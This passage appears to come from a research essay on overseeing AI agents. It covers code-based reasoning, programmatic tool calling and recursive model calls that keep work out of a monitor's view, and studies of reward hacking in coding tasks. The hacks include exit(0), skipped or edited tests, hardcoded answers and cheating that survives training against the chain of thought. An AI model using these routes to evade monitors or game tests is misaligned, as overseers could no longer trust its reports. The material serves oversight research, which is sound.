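- Optimisation, which scores many candidates and keeps the best. The source contains the scoring rule, but the rejected candidates usually disappear when the program ends.
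- Simulation, which applies fixed rules step by step to a model of some process, such as a queue or an epidemic.

Ready-made software can also do algebra and some logical deduction. As Lin and Xu argue, a program for such work is far shorter than the work written out.

The model still has to decide what to look for, turn it into exact rules and judge whether the result answers the question. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this work in three small open models, using another model to read their responses. It found that Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the three, set subgoals, checked results and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its responses, but backtracked, giving up on one approach to try another, in only 44%. In purely written reasoning, backtracking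 is typically the most common of these behaviours. Perhaps some of the failed attempts now happen inside the programs, but the study did not test this.

Training can remove much of the remaining text. Hwang and colleagues trained a small model to write one brief plan and then reason only in code, with no text between programs. It took 99.2% of its final answers from the interpreter's output. On five sets of competition problems it averaged 78.1%, compared with 73.8% for a model that was built on the same base but alternated between text and code. Its responses still averaged about 13,500 tokens, but after the plan an overseer would have only code and output to read.

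The need for exact rules limits what an agent can hide in this way. A few lines of code can describe a chessboard completely, but a plan to deceive a colleague depends on what the colleague knows and is likely to notice, and nobody can write rules for that in a short program. The agent would still have to work out such a plan in its chain of thought or within its forward passes, unless its program could call another language model.

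## Programmatic tool calling and recursive language models: results the model never reads

When a model solves a mathematics problem by writing a program, the intermediate values stay out of its context window as a side effect. Developers have since pursued this deliberately, building agents whose programs query databases, move documents and call other language models, then return only a short result to the model that wrote them.

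### Actions written as code

An agent normally uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a search function and the words to search for. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model then writes its next request. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, which replaces these requests with Python programs. Program-aided language models had used code for calculation, but a CodeAct agent uses it for every action. Each tool becomes a function, so one program can call several tools, pass the output of one to the next and repeat the sequence for every item in a list.

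The researchers tested 17 models on 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that usually required several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks when it called tools with code and 53.7% when it requested them in plain text. It also needed fewer turns with code, 5.5 on average instead of 7.7. Weaker models of the time gained little from using code, and no open model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

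Fewer turns save time and money, but they give a monitor less to read. Between requests, a model may write down what it has learned and what it plans to do, but it can't do this while a program makes ten requests in a row.

### Moving data without reading it

In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommended a similar design for agents that use many outside services. These agents often connect to the services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Software for these agents usually puts a description of every available tool into the context window at the start, which can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, and then adds every result. To copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive to a customer's record, the model has to read the whole transcript and then write it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens and introduce copying mistakes.

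In Anthropic's design, each tool is a file of code in a folder. The agent opens only the files it needs and writes a program that moves the transcript directly. In Anthropic's example, token use falls 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. This saving comes from loading fewer tool descriptions, and it is a single illustration, so it is weak evidence of how much an agent saves by leaving results unread.

A program can also filter data before the model reads any of it. If the program fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and prints five, the model reads only those five. Anthropic gives privacy as a reason for doing this, along with cost and speed. Customers' phone numbers can go from a spreadsheet to a database without entering the model's context, and the software can replace them with placeholders if the program tries to print them.

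### Programmatic tool calling

Later that month, Anthropic added programmatic tool calling to its developer platform. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how it works. The model writes a Python program that can call the developer's tools as functions, and the program runs in a sandbox. At each tool call, the program pauses while the platform sends the request to the developer's application. The application carries out the request and returns the result to the program, which then resumes. A program can make many such calls, but only its printed output enters the context window when it ends.

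Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that programmatic tool calling cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal information-retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. Programmatic tool calling also reduces waiting, because the model can write a program that makes 20 tool calls in one run instead of about 20.

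The savings depend on the task. Anthropic's current documentation reports that programmatic tool calling cut input tokens by 38% on a project-management test with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On customer-service tasks that needed only one or two calls per turn, it raised costs by about 8%. It helps most when the model doesn't need to reason between calls, and Anthropic advises against it when the model should examine every result. This is somewhat reassuring for oversight, since much of the reasoning that disappears would have been routine, but the model that writes the program decides which results to examine.

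Other developers have adopted the same pattern. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, calls it Code Mode, and in November 2026 Anthropic added an experimental feature of that name to Claude Code, its programming agent. Vonk's *Code Mode* (2026) points out that users see the script and its outcome instead of each step. InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (2026) reports that the feature also changes how Claude Code's automatic checks review individual commands and file edits.

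### Checking the expenses of 20 employees

Anthropic illustrates programmatic tool calling with a question about an engineering team: who exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter? The team has 20 members with 50 to 100 expense records each. With ordinary tool calls, all the records enter the context window and the model adds up the amounts itself. A simplified version of Anthropic's program does it like this:

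```python
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    spent = sum(e["amount"] for e in get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3"))
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over.append((person["name"], spent, limit))
print(over)
```

The program makes 41 tool calls: one for the list of members, 20 for their expenses and 20 for their budgets. It then prints the two or three people who spent too much. Anthropic estimates that the model receives about 1 kilobyte of data instead of 200.

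| Item | In the context window | In the sandbox | What a log could keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program | Yes | Yes | The full text |
| The 41 tool calls | No | Yes | All of them, because the developer's application answers each one |
| Employee list, expense records and budgets | No | Yes | All of them, for the same reason |
| Totals of people over the limit | Yes | Yes | The printed figures |
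| Totals of everyone else | No | Yes | Nothing, unless the sandbox records variables |

So the totals for people who stayed within their budgets are the only values that exist nowhere outside the sandbox, and anyone with the logged records could recalculate them.

Such a log is easy to build. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes software that intercepts every tool call before it takes effect, can hold it for a person's approval, and records it. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference*, a developer can shorten the result the model receives while the log keeps the original, but by default the software starts deleting records of finished runs once there are more than 50.

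The log could matter even in this simple case. *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, a tutorial for developers (Navid, 2025), describes the data for a version of the task with eight employees. Each record has a category, such as travel or equipment, and a status, and only approved expenses count towards the budget. If the records for the 20 employees had the same form, the program above would be wrong because, like Anthropic's original, it adds up every amount it receives. An engineer who bought an expensive laptop could appear to have overspent on travel. The output would be a plausible list of names and figures, and neither the model nor a monitor reading its transcript would see a record that exposed the mistake.

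With ordinary tool calls, the model would at least see the categories. But in Navid's version, those calls put about 52,000 tokens into a single turn, and the model has to add up hundreds of amounts without a calculator. A person who knew the record format could find the mistake in the program by reading one line.

### Recursive language models

Programmatic tool calling keeps tool results out of the context window, but the user's prompt still goes in. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, moved the prompt out as well, so that a model could work on texts far longer than its context window. Their algorithm has five steps:

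1. The software starts a Python session that keeps its variables from one program to the next. It stores the prompt in a variable and provides a function that calls a language model.
2. The main model receives only a description of the prompt, such as its length, its opening words and how to access the rest.
3. The main model writes a program. The program can search the prompt, cut it into pieces, call a model on each piece and store the replies in variables.
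4. The software runs the program. It adds the program to the main model's history, along with the length of any printed output and a short excerpt from it.
5. The third and fourth steps repeat until a program sets a variable called `Final`. The software returns the value of this variable to the user.

The restriction in the fourth step is deliberate. It forces the main model to keep long texts in variables. The answer is also a variable, so it can be longer than the context window, and the main model may return an answer it has never read in full.

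For example, suppose the prompt is a list of 3,000 questions, and the user wants to know how many of them ask about a place. The main model could write:

```python
labels = [ask_model("Reply 'place' or 'other': what is this about? " + q)
          for q in prompt.splitlines()]
Final = labels.count("place")
```

This starts 3,000 model calls but adds only three lines of code to the main model's history. No exact rule separates questions about places from other questions, so an ordinary program could only look for keywords. The need for exact rules limited what a program could take over in competition mathematics, and model calls remove that need.

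Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets. The fourth column shows results when the prompt was in a variable but programs could not call a model.

| Task | Prompt length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Prompt in a variable | With model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
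| Questions about a body of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research in 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Labelling and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Finding pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from storing the prompt in a variable. GPT-5 by itself scored zero on the documents because they do not fit in its context window. An ordinary coding agent that could read them from a file scored 94.0, slightly more than the recursive system. Model calls made more difference on the last two tasks, which require judging nearly every entry.

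Average costs are moderate, but costs vary widely between runs. The median run cost less than using GPT-5 alone, while a few runs that had trouble finding an answer raised the average. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, made thousands of calls for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reports mixed results from a smaller replication, which ran two open models once each on 20 labelling tasks. DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0% by itself to 42.1% as a recursive model, but Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek's 0% is misleading because it had found answers but lost the marks for giving them in the wrong format. On a simple search task, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds by itself, 89.3 seconds as a recursive model, and 344.5 seconds when the models it called could also make recursive calls.

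The method can also move reasoning out of the main transcript. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of problems that require long chains of reasoning. It solved 38.7% in the ordinary way, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with hints about how to divide the problems. Without hints, the recursive method raised its score from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess but lowered it from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics. When the method succeeds, much of the work that would have been in one chain of thought is spread over many calls.

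In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study the theoretical power of a version in which a model can hand a subtask to a copy of itself that starts with an empty context. Only the copy's answer returns to the parent. They prove that if each context is limited to S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input, such a system can solve any problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S. A model that kept all its reasoning in one context would need a context of exponential length for the same problems.

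The proof limits only the length of each context. The copies may have to be nested exponentially deep, and together they still write an enormous amount of text, so recursion alone does not increase opaque serial depth. But nearly all of that text is outside the main transcript, and a monitor that reads only the main transcript will miss it.

### When the source does not settle what the program does

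The source code for repeated squaring and for the search for six consecutive numbers contains everything that determines the results, so a reader with enough time could work out either result from the text. That isn't true of a program that uses outside data, trains a model or calls one.

Outside data is the mildest case. In Navid's version of the expenses task, the agent should look up a special budget only for people who have spent more than the standard $5,000. A reader of such a program cannot tell whose budget it will look up, but can see what it does in either case. Anthropic says these conditions save time because the sandbox evaluates them without waiting for the model. The model therefore makes no decision at that point and writes no reason for one. It is worse if a program runs downloaded text as code, because its source does not even show the possible actions. Anthropic's documentation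 warns developers about this risk.

A program that trains a model makes decisions that depend on what the training produces. In one of Wang, Chen and colleagues' demonstrations, an agent downloads a table of data and trains a regression model, which predicts one quantity from several others. The code shows the training method but not the resulting coefficients. People can print and interpret the few coefficients of a simple regression, but nobody can tell what a large neural network will do by looking at its billions of weights. Sheffield and colleagues count training code as readable, which is reasonable for the code itself. But if a program trains a network and then acts on its predictions, the reasons for those actions are in the weights.

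Model calls bring the same problem into very short programs:

```python
for message in inbox:
    if ask_model("Should the manager see this? " + message) == "yes":
        forward(message, manager)
```

Every line of the code is clear, but the code doesn't determine which messages the manager will receive. That depends on how the called model interprets the question, and its answer may vary from one run to the next. A sender could also influence the answer by putting an instruction in the message.

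An agent planning to deceive a colleague could use calls like these to delegate a part of the plan that is too vague to write as exact rules. A program could have one model draft ten misleading explanations and another choose the most convincing, then print only that one. A reader would probably notice the request for misleading explanations in the source. But a program can also build its prompts from earlier replies, so the revealing words may not appear in the source at all.

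Source code still shows what a program can do with the replies. Whatever the model answers, the program above can only forward messages to the manager. Developers can add further limits, and Anthropic's platform lets them choose which tools a program may call. A reviewer learns less from the source if the called model can write and run programs itself, as it can in a recursive language model with more than one level. Approving the first program then also means approving programs that have not been written yet. Developers have a reason to permit this, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, allowing three levels raised GPT-5's score on finding pairs from 58.0 to 76.0.

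Developers of coding agents want programs to be able to start other agents too. A shell script, the usual way to combine commands, can only combine programs. Ronacher (2026) explains in *What is Codemode* that starting a second agent is normally a function of the trusted software around the model, and that this software may run on a different machine from the script. Code Mode can make such functions available inside a program.

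### Shorter transcripts and longer logs

Keeping results out of the context window can make an agent easier to oversee. In the expenses task, a monitor can read seven lines of code much more carefully than 52,000 tokens of receipts and approvals. The code also shows the rule it applies. When a model adds up the amounts itself, it may write only the totals, so nobody can be sure which records it included. Anthropic similarly argues that loops and conditions are explicit in a program but only implicit in a model's reasoning. Keeping results out of the context window also means the model never reads an instruction hidden in an expense description, unless the program prints it.

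Model calls also leave better evidence than ordinary computation does. A log of the program that labels questions would contain 3,000 short prompts and replies, any of which a monitor could check, while a log of repeated squaring would be a list of enormous numbers. Wang found out why runs failed by reading the raw output. In one run, DeepSeek was supposed to find "magic numbers" hidden in a long text but instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are unusually stable.

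Wang had only 20 samples for each condition. Nobody will read the full log of an agent that makes thousands of calls a day, so a second model would have to do most of the reading, which could cost about as much as the original work. Anthropic retains data from its sandboxes for up to 30 days, so a later investigation would depend on which logs the developer had stored.

A complete log also undoes some of the privacy that Anthropic gives as a reason for the design. The customers' phone numbers never reach the model, but the log has to include them so that an overseer can check what the program did with them.

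## Reward hacking in coding tasks: reading the code compared with reading the reasoning

Logs and source code record what an agent did, but an overseer usually also wants to know what it was trying to do. Coding tasks are useful for measuring how much it helps to read the agent's reasoning as well, because agents often cheat on these tasks and researchers can sometimes be certain that they did.

Developers usually grade coding tasks with unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check its results. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, a model earns a reward when its code passes, and the training makes whatever it did more likely in future. That includes reward hacking, where the code passes without doing the task. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up the prices in a shopping basket, and the only test checks that prices of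 5, 10 and 20 come to 35. This function passes:

```python
def total(prices):
    return 35
```

Anyone who reads these two lines can see that they don't add anything up, but it is harder to tell why the agent wrote them. It may have been cheating, or it may have forgotten to replace a placeholder, as human programmers sometimes do. In a real project, the lines would also be harder to spot among thousands of others.

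### The same monitor with and without the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI caught a model cheating during its training. The model was from the same family as o1 and o3-mini and was better than either at hard reasoning tasks. It had to add features to software projects so that all the unit tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker programmer, prompted to look for signs that the model had tricked or skipped the tests without writing the feature.

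During training, the agent discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One called `exit(0)` to end the program before all the tests had run. The other raised an error that made the testing software skip a test. One version of the monitor was given only the agent's tool calls, including its code, and its final output. The other was also given its chain of thought. A simple text search could later find both tricks in the agent's code, so the researchers could calculate each version's recall, the share of actual hacks it flagged.

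The monitor caught 60% of the hacks without the reasoning and 95% with it. Recall rose most for `exit(0)`, from 40% to 93%. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 81% without the reasoning and 77% with it, so the extra catches did not come from flagging indiscriminately. The precision figures are rough because the monitors looked for any misconduct, while the researchers counted only these two tricks.

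GPT-4o, monitoring the code, caught only 60% of the `exit(0)` hacks, although a text search could find them. The command was visible, but it is an ordinary way to end a program, and the monitor had to recognise that here it also prevented the tests from running. The researchers could write their search only because they already knew the trick. The 60% recall therefore reflects how well GPT-4o understood the code, and a more capable monitor might have closed some of the gap.

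Cheating was much easier to recognise in the reasoning. In one run, the agent wrote that the tests checked only a certain function, that a real solution would be "hard", and that it could "fudge" the function by making it always return true. A monitor can recognise this as cheating without knowing the project, which helps explain how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Baker and colleagues suggest that a model writes such plans down because each token depends on the text before it. A model that has just proposed skipping the tests is more likely to skip them than to write a real solution, so training that rewards the hack also rewards the plan.

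The monitor with access to the reasoning also found rarer hacks, such as recovering the reference solution from a file that should have been deleted. It flagged the test-skipping trick before OpenAI's staff noticed it. But the 95% recall covers only the two tricks that a text search can find, and nobody knows how many others both monitors missed.

### Secret side tasks

In January 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, published a comparison that covered more kinds of misconduct. Its prototype evaluation gives an agent a main task and a secret side task, which the agent must complete without alerting a monitor. The evaluation has six main tasks, mostly involving software or research, and nine side tasks, such as copying a line of text to a file, installing a package with a known security flaw or solving a difficult puzzle. The monitor reads the main task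 and a transcript of the run, then estimates the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

The table includes METR's results as corrected in July 2026. METR first reported that reasoning raised the catch rate for GPT-5 by more than 50 percentage points, but the corrected increase is 28 points.

| Study | Agent | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning |
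| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baker and colleagues, ending the run early | OpenAI model in training | 40% | 93% |
| Baker and colleagues, skipping tests | OpenAI model in training | 80% | 97% |
| METR, secret side tasks | GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| METR, secret side tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

METR's figures are averages over several monitors, including some weak ones, and cover only runs in which the agent completed the side task. The two agents' results are not directly comparable because their runs differ. Seeing the reasoning may have helped monitors less with Claude because METR had only summaries of it, or because monitors already caught Claude so often without it.

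METR read the transcripts and found that most monitors described the agents' actions accurately but did not always rate them suspicious enough to flag. GPT-4o, for example, reported that an agent had run a program that searches for security holes, but treated this as possibly part of the assigned task. The strongest monitors usually failed when the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and then only had to write a short answer. In those cases, even a monitor that read the commands and code perfectly might have found nothing suspicious without access to the reasoning.

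The agents were often clumsy. METR had not trained them to hide their side tasks, and GPT-5 sometimes repeated a suspicious command. More skilful agents would probably be caught less often, though it is unclear whether the drop would be larger for monitors that see the reasoning or for those that don't.

### When training changes the reasoning

Because reasoning is good evidence of cheating, a developer might want to penalise a model for reasoning about cheating. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced agent. They told the agent not to change the tests but left it able to do so. A solution counted as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after the researchers undid the agent's changes to them. At first the reward depended only on passing. The agent cheated more and more, but halfway through training, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught nearly every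 case.

The researchers then trained another copy that earned a reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor flagged nothing. This agent produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating. In a typical case, the agent discussed possible fixes and files to check, then changed a test to always pass. The researchers call this obfuscated reward hacking.

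Here the code was better evidence than the reasoning, because comparing the test files before and after the agent's edits would have revealed the altered test. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple hack could succeed only because the monitor did not see the agent's actions. They expect complex hacks, like other long tasks, to be harder to carry out without open reasoning. If so, the code is a useful fallback mainly for simple hacks.

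Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if holding back makes their models slightly less capable. Developers have sometimes applied such pressure by accident. In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had mistakenly graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic, one of which exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

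A flawed reward can also make reasoning uninformative even when nobody grades the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on tasks whose rewards contradicted their instructions. In the coding task, the models were told to write correct programs, but a program earned a reward only if it passed some of its ten tests and failed others. Of the other two tasks, one rewarded models for exceeding a word limit and the other for preferring text by Google's Gemini to text by Claude. By the end of training, the models hacked the reward in 59% to 100% of runs, depending on the task and model. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. Most of the reasoning was still about following the instructions, even though the outputs violated them.

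The coding results varied greatly between training runs. In some runs, the reasoning contained a draft of the program, which the monitor could check and often found wrong. In others, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", and the monitor had nothing to check. So when the monitor succeeded on coding tasks, it did so largely by reading code, and an overseer with the finished program could have made the same check.

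Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They had another model compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers from the first round of training and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again, adding this description to the prompt in half of its attempts, so that it learned to mention the description in its reasoning even when it wasn't in the prompt. The monitor then flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. One model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" before doing so. But the average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so a developer would still have to correct the reward. In the task about Gemini and Claude, the monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models.

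The reasoning of newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may be less useful even without such obvious mistakes. But OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the evasion it found came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions, so a model can behave better on average while becoming harder to check.

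### Necessary reasoning can still leave out a reason

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Melody Guan and colleagues, which shares several authors with the OpenAI study, calls a system monitorable if a monitor can accurately predict a chosen property of its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and also follows Guan's group in separating properties of the outcome, the process and the influences on an answer. Careful reading of the code can often establish whether a program cheats on its tests, which is a property of the outcome. The finished code usually contains little evidence of which steps the agent considered (process) or why it chose this program (influence).

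Even when a model needs written reasoning to do a task, it may not need to write about the particular influence a monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues identified this gap in the argument that reasoning should be more reliable when the model needs it for the task. They gave small open models difficult classification problems, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 details about a patient. To be sure that the reasoning was necessary, they looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it.

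To measure the influence of a detail such as the patient's sex, they removed it from the prompt and compared the results over a thousand or more chains of thought. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it. Then at least a fifth of its correct answers with the detail depended on it, because (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2. If the chains of thought included every influence, the detail would appear as a reason in at least a fifth of the chains that led to those correct answers. Guan's group uses the same minimum in its score.

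The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and a note about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. When Bürger and colleagues added the detail only after the model had reached an answer, sex had 7% of its usual effect and the thyroxine note had 14%. This suggests that the details had mostly worked by changing the reasoning as the model wrote it.

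The tasks were harmless, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. The calculation also assumes that a detail with a measurable effect was important enough to mention. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the thing being monitored, which fits earlier experiments where monitors did almost perfectly. A long plan for sabotage probably requires such steps, but a slight preference for an easy fix over a correct one may not, so a coding agent could reason at length about a bug without mentioning what influenced its choice of fix.

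### Requiring an agent to explain its actions

An overseer could require the agent to give a reason for each action, whatever its chain of thought contains. To test whether the reasons are honest, researchers need runs in which the agent certainly cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) produces such runs by altering the tests in two existing sets of programming tasks so that the tests contradict the task's instructions. An agent might be instructed to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any agent that passes has cheated, perhaps with a line such as `if x == 7: return False`.

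Leading models in 2025 often cheated on tasks from real software projects. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when one expected test result was wrong, but only 2.9% of similar tasks based on short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others recognised the test input, counted how many times the test had called the function, or redefined when two values count as equal.

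Zhong and colleagues then asked two Claude models to find the cheating in transcripts of the runs. The models caught 86% to 89% of it in the short problems. In the larger projects, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 57% to 65%. In one case, an agent had to stop a program from using outdated settings, but a faulty test required the program to prefer them. The agent complied with the test and said this preserved "backward compatibility", meaning support for older software. Claude Opus 4 accepted the explanation. The agent may have misunderstood the task, but its explanation made the code look more reasonable than it was.

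Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, tested mandatory explanations on the short problems from ImpossibleBench. Their software blocks each command until the agent has chosen one of seven types of action, such as collecting information or making a lasting change, and written a reason of at least 20 characters. It then runs the command, compares the files with their earlier state and records the result where the agent cannot alter it.

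They illustrate the purpose with this command:

```
sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py
```

Suppose an agent runs a command that comments out line 22 of a test file, so the interpreter ignores that line. The agent might be running a brief experiment to locate a fault, or disabling a check that it cannot satisfy, and the command is the same in both cases. But if the agent says it is only reading files, the changed file proves that this is false.

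Two open models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of these, the reasons the agent gave revealed the cheating. One agent mentioned a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The automatic comparison of declared types with effects found a mismatch in only three runs, and the agent's reasons had revealed the cheating in all three. It could not find mismatches in changes made with the file-editing tool, because the software itself chooses the type for those changes. In the five runs that neither method exposed, the agent gave a general reason or only described a problem with the test.

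A 90% exposure rate shows that these two models were candid in a setting that gave them no incentive to hide anything. The experiment did not compare the reasons with what a reviewer could have found in the code alone. In the 16 runs where the agent altered the test file, a list of changed files would have directed a reviewer to that file.

An admission of cheating is strong evidence, since an agent has little to gain from a false confession. An innocent reason is much weaker evidence, and the software can't check it; it can only check the declared type against the files. If developers rewarded agents for giving acceptable reasons, the agents might learn to write them whatever they did, as OpenAI's agent learned to write acceptable reasoning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a short generated explanation may not contain the same information as the reasoning trace.

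### Purpose, rejected alternatives and expected effects

A monitor that sees only actions has the agent's commands, edits, test results and finished program. These usually show what changed, and they are hard to fake if the surrounding software records them. They are less useful for judging why the agent made the change. The function that always returns 35 is wrong whatever the agent intended, but a developer needs to know whether to expect similar errors. If the agent forgot to replace a placeholder, it needs a reminder, but a deliberate shortcut suggests that the training rewards shortcuts.

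Finished code contains only the option the agent chose. When OpenAI's agent made a function always return true, its reasoning showed that it had considered a real implementation and rejected it as too hard. A reviewer with only the code might have concluded that the agent did not know what the function was for. Seeing rejected options also helps when reviewing honest work, because a reviewer who knows that the agent tried the obvious fix and it failed does not have to ask for it.

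Reasoning can also include a prediction of what a program will do, which an overseer can compare with what happens. EPISTEME makes a crude version of this comparison when it checks whether a supposedly read-only command changed a file. Without a prediction, an overseer cannot tell an unexpected result from an intended one. Predictions are especially important for programs whose results a reader cannot work out in time, such as the repeated-squaring program that might delete a folder.

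## The Pvote review and the Underhanded C Contest: expert readers and misleading source

Agents that cheat on coding tasks often do it openly, by editing a test or hard-coding the expected answer. Cheating can be much harder to spot when the author sets out to mislead readers. Older evidence on this comes from software security, where researchers have planted faults in programs for experts to find and programmers have competed to write malicious code that looks innocent.

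### A voting program with a planted bug

Someone who helps write voting machine software could change an election result without breaking into anything. Ka-Ping Yee designed Pvote, a small voting program in Python, so that outsiders could check it for such tampering. Yee and the computer scientist David Wagner deliberately put at least one bug into a version of Pvote, which they gave to security experts in 2007.

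*The Ka-Ping challenge* (Financial Cryptography, 2013) reproduces Wagner's description of the test, which he wrote when he published the altered code as a Christmas puzzle. Because it was a puzzle, he did not reveal the bug or say whether the experts had found it. He did describe the test conditions, which show how much help he and Yee thought a reviewer needed.

The reviewers knew there was something to find, and that it was in a region of 100 lines in one file. They had papers on Pvote's design and an assurance document with detailed reasons why the program should be secure. They could also question Yee and Wagner, who warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, Yee and Wagner promised to answer truthfully whenever the reviewers could in principle check the answer mechanically or with an independent source, which included questions about Python, the text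 of the program and its behaviour when run.

The same rule would suit an agent that answers questions about its own code, because an overseer can check what a function returns for a given input but cannot check why the agent wrote it that way.

Before an election, officials usually test the count by casting sample ballots, typically with at least one vote for each candidate. Yee and Wagner chose a bug that this test would not reveal. Comparing the altered code with the original would have exposed the bug quickly, so Wagner left the original out of the material he published. When an agent writes a new program, reviewers have no trusted version to compare it with.

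### Review without a warning

Most reviewers do not know whether a program contains a serious flaw, let alone which 100 lines to read. In one online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code that did not properly check the data it received. A warning helped some find the flaw, but many still missed it unless the code resembled a well-known kind of attack. Developers also report that they find it hard to spot security problems that arise from interactions between parts of a program.

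In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) deliberately added to the web application Anchor CMS. Research on code review has generally found that developers recognise some familiar vulnerabilities, but reviews are not very effective at finding security problems overall.

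*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested whether developers review code more carefully when it is labelled as written by a language model. The researchers tracked developers' eye movements while they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to a language model. Each of these passages was labelled for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code. The developers spent longer on labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly. Eye movements cannot show whether the extra time helped anyone find a fault.

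Developers who use coding assistants also have to judge code they did not write. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure program, with or without it. Many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. The researchers had told them security would be evaluated, yet only a few explicitly considered it while using Copilot.

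This study was about writing code, so it gives no detection rate for reviewers. It does suggest that seeing code work can reassure people who should keep looking for faults. None of the code in these studies was written to make a fault look innocent, and faults disguised that way are probably even harder for reviewers to find.

### Obfuscated and underhanded code

Obfuscated code is hard to understand, and usually anyone can see that it is. Here is a harmless example in Python:

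```python
print((lambda _: _ * -~_ // 2)(100))
```

This line prints 5050, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It uses an underscore as a variable name and writes "add one" as `-~`. A reviewer who could not follow it would still know that it needed explaining, and could reject it.

*Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) defines underhanded code as code that appears benign but is malicious. In a mailing-list discussion, Wheeler added that people easily think they understand such code but are wrong about what it does. He contrasted it with entries to a long-running competition for obfuscated C programs, which are so bizarre that readers have to analyse them deeply to learn what they do.

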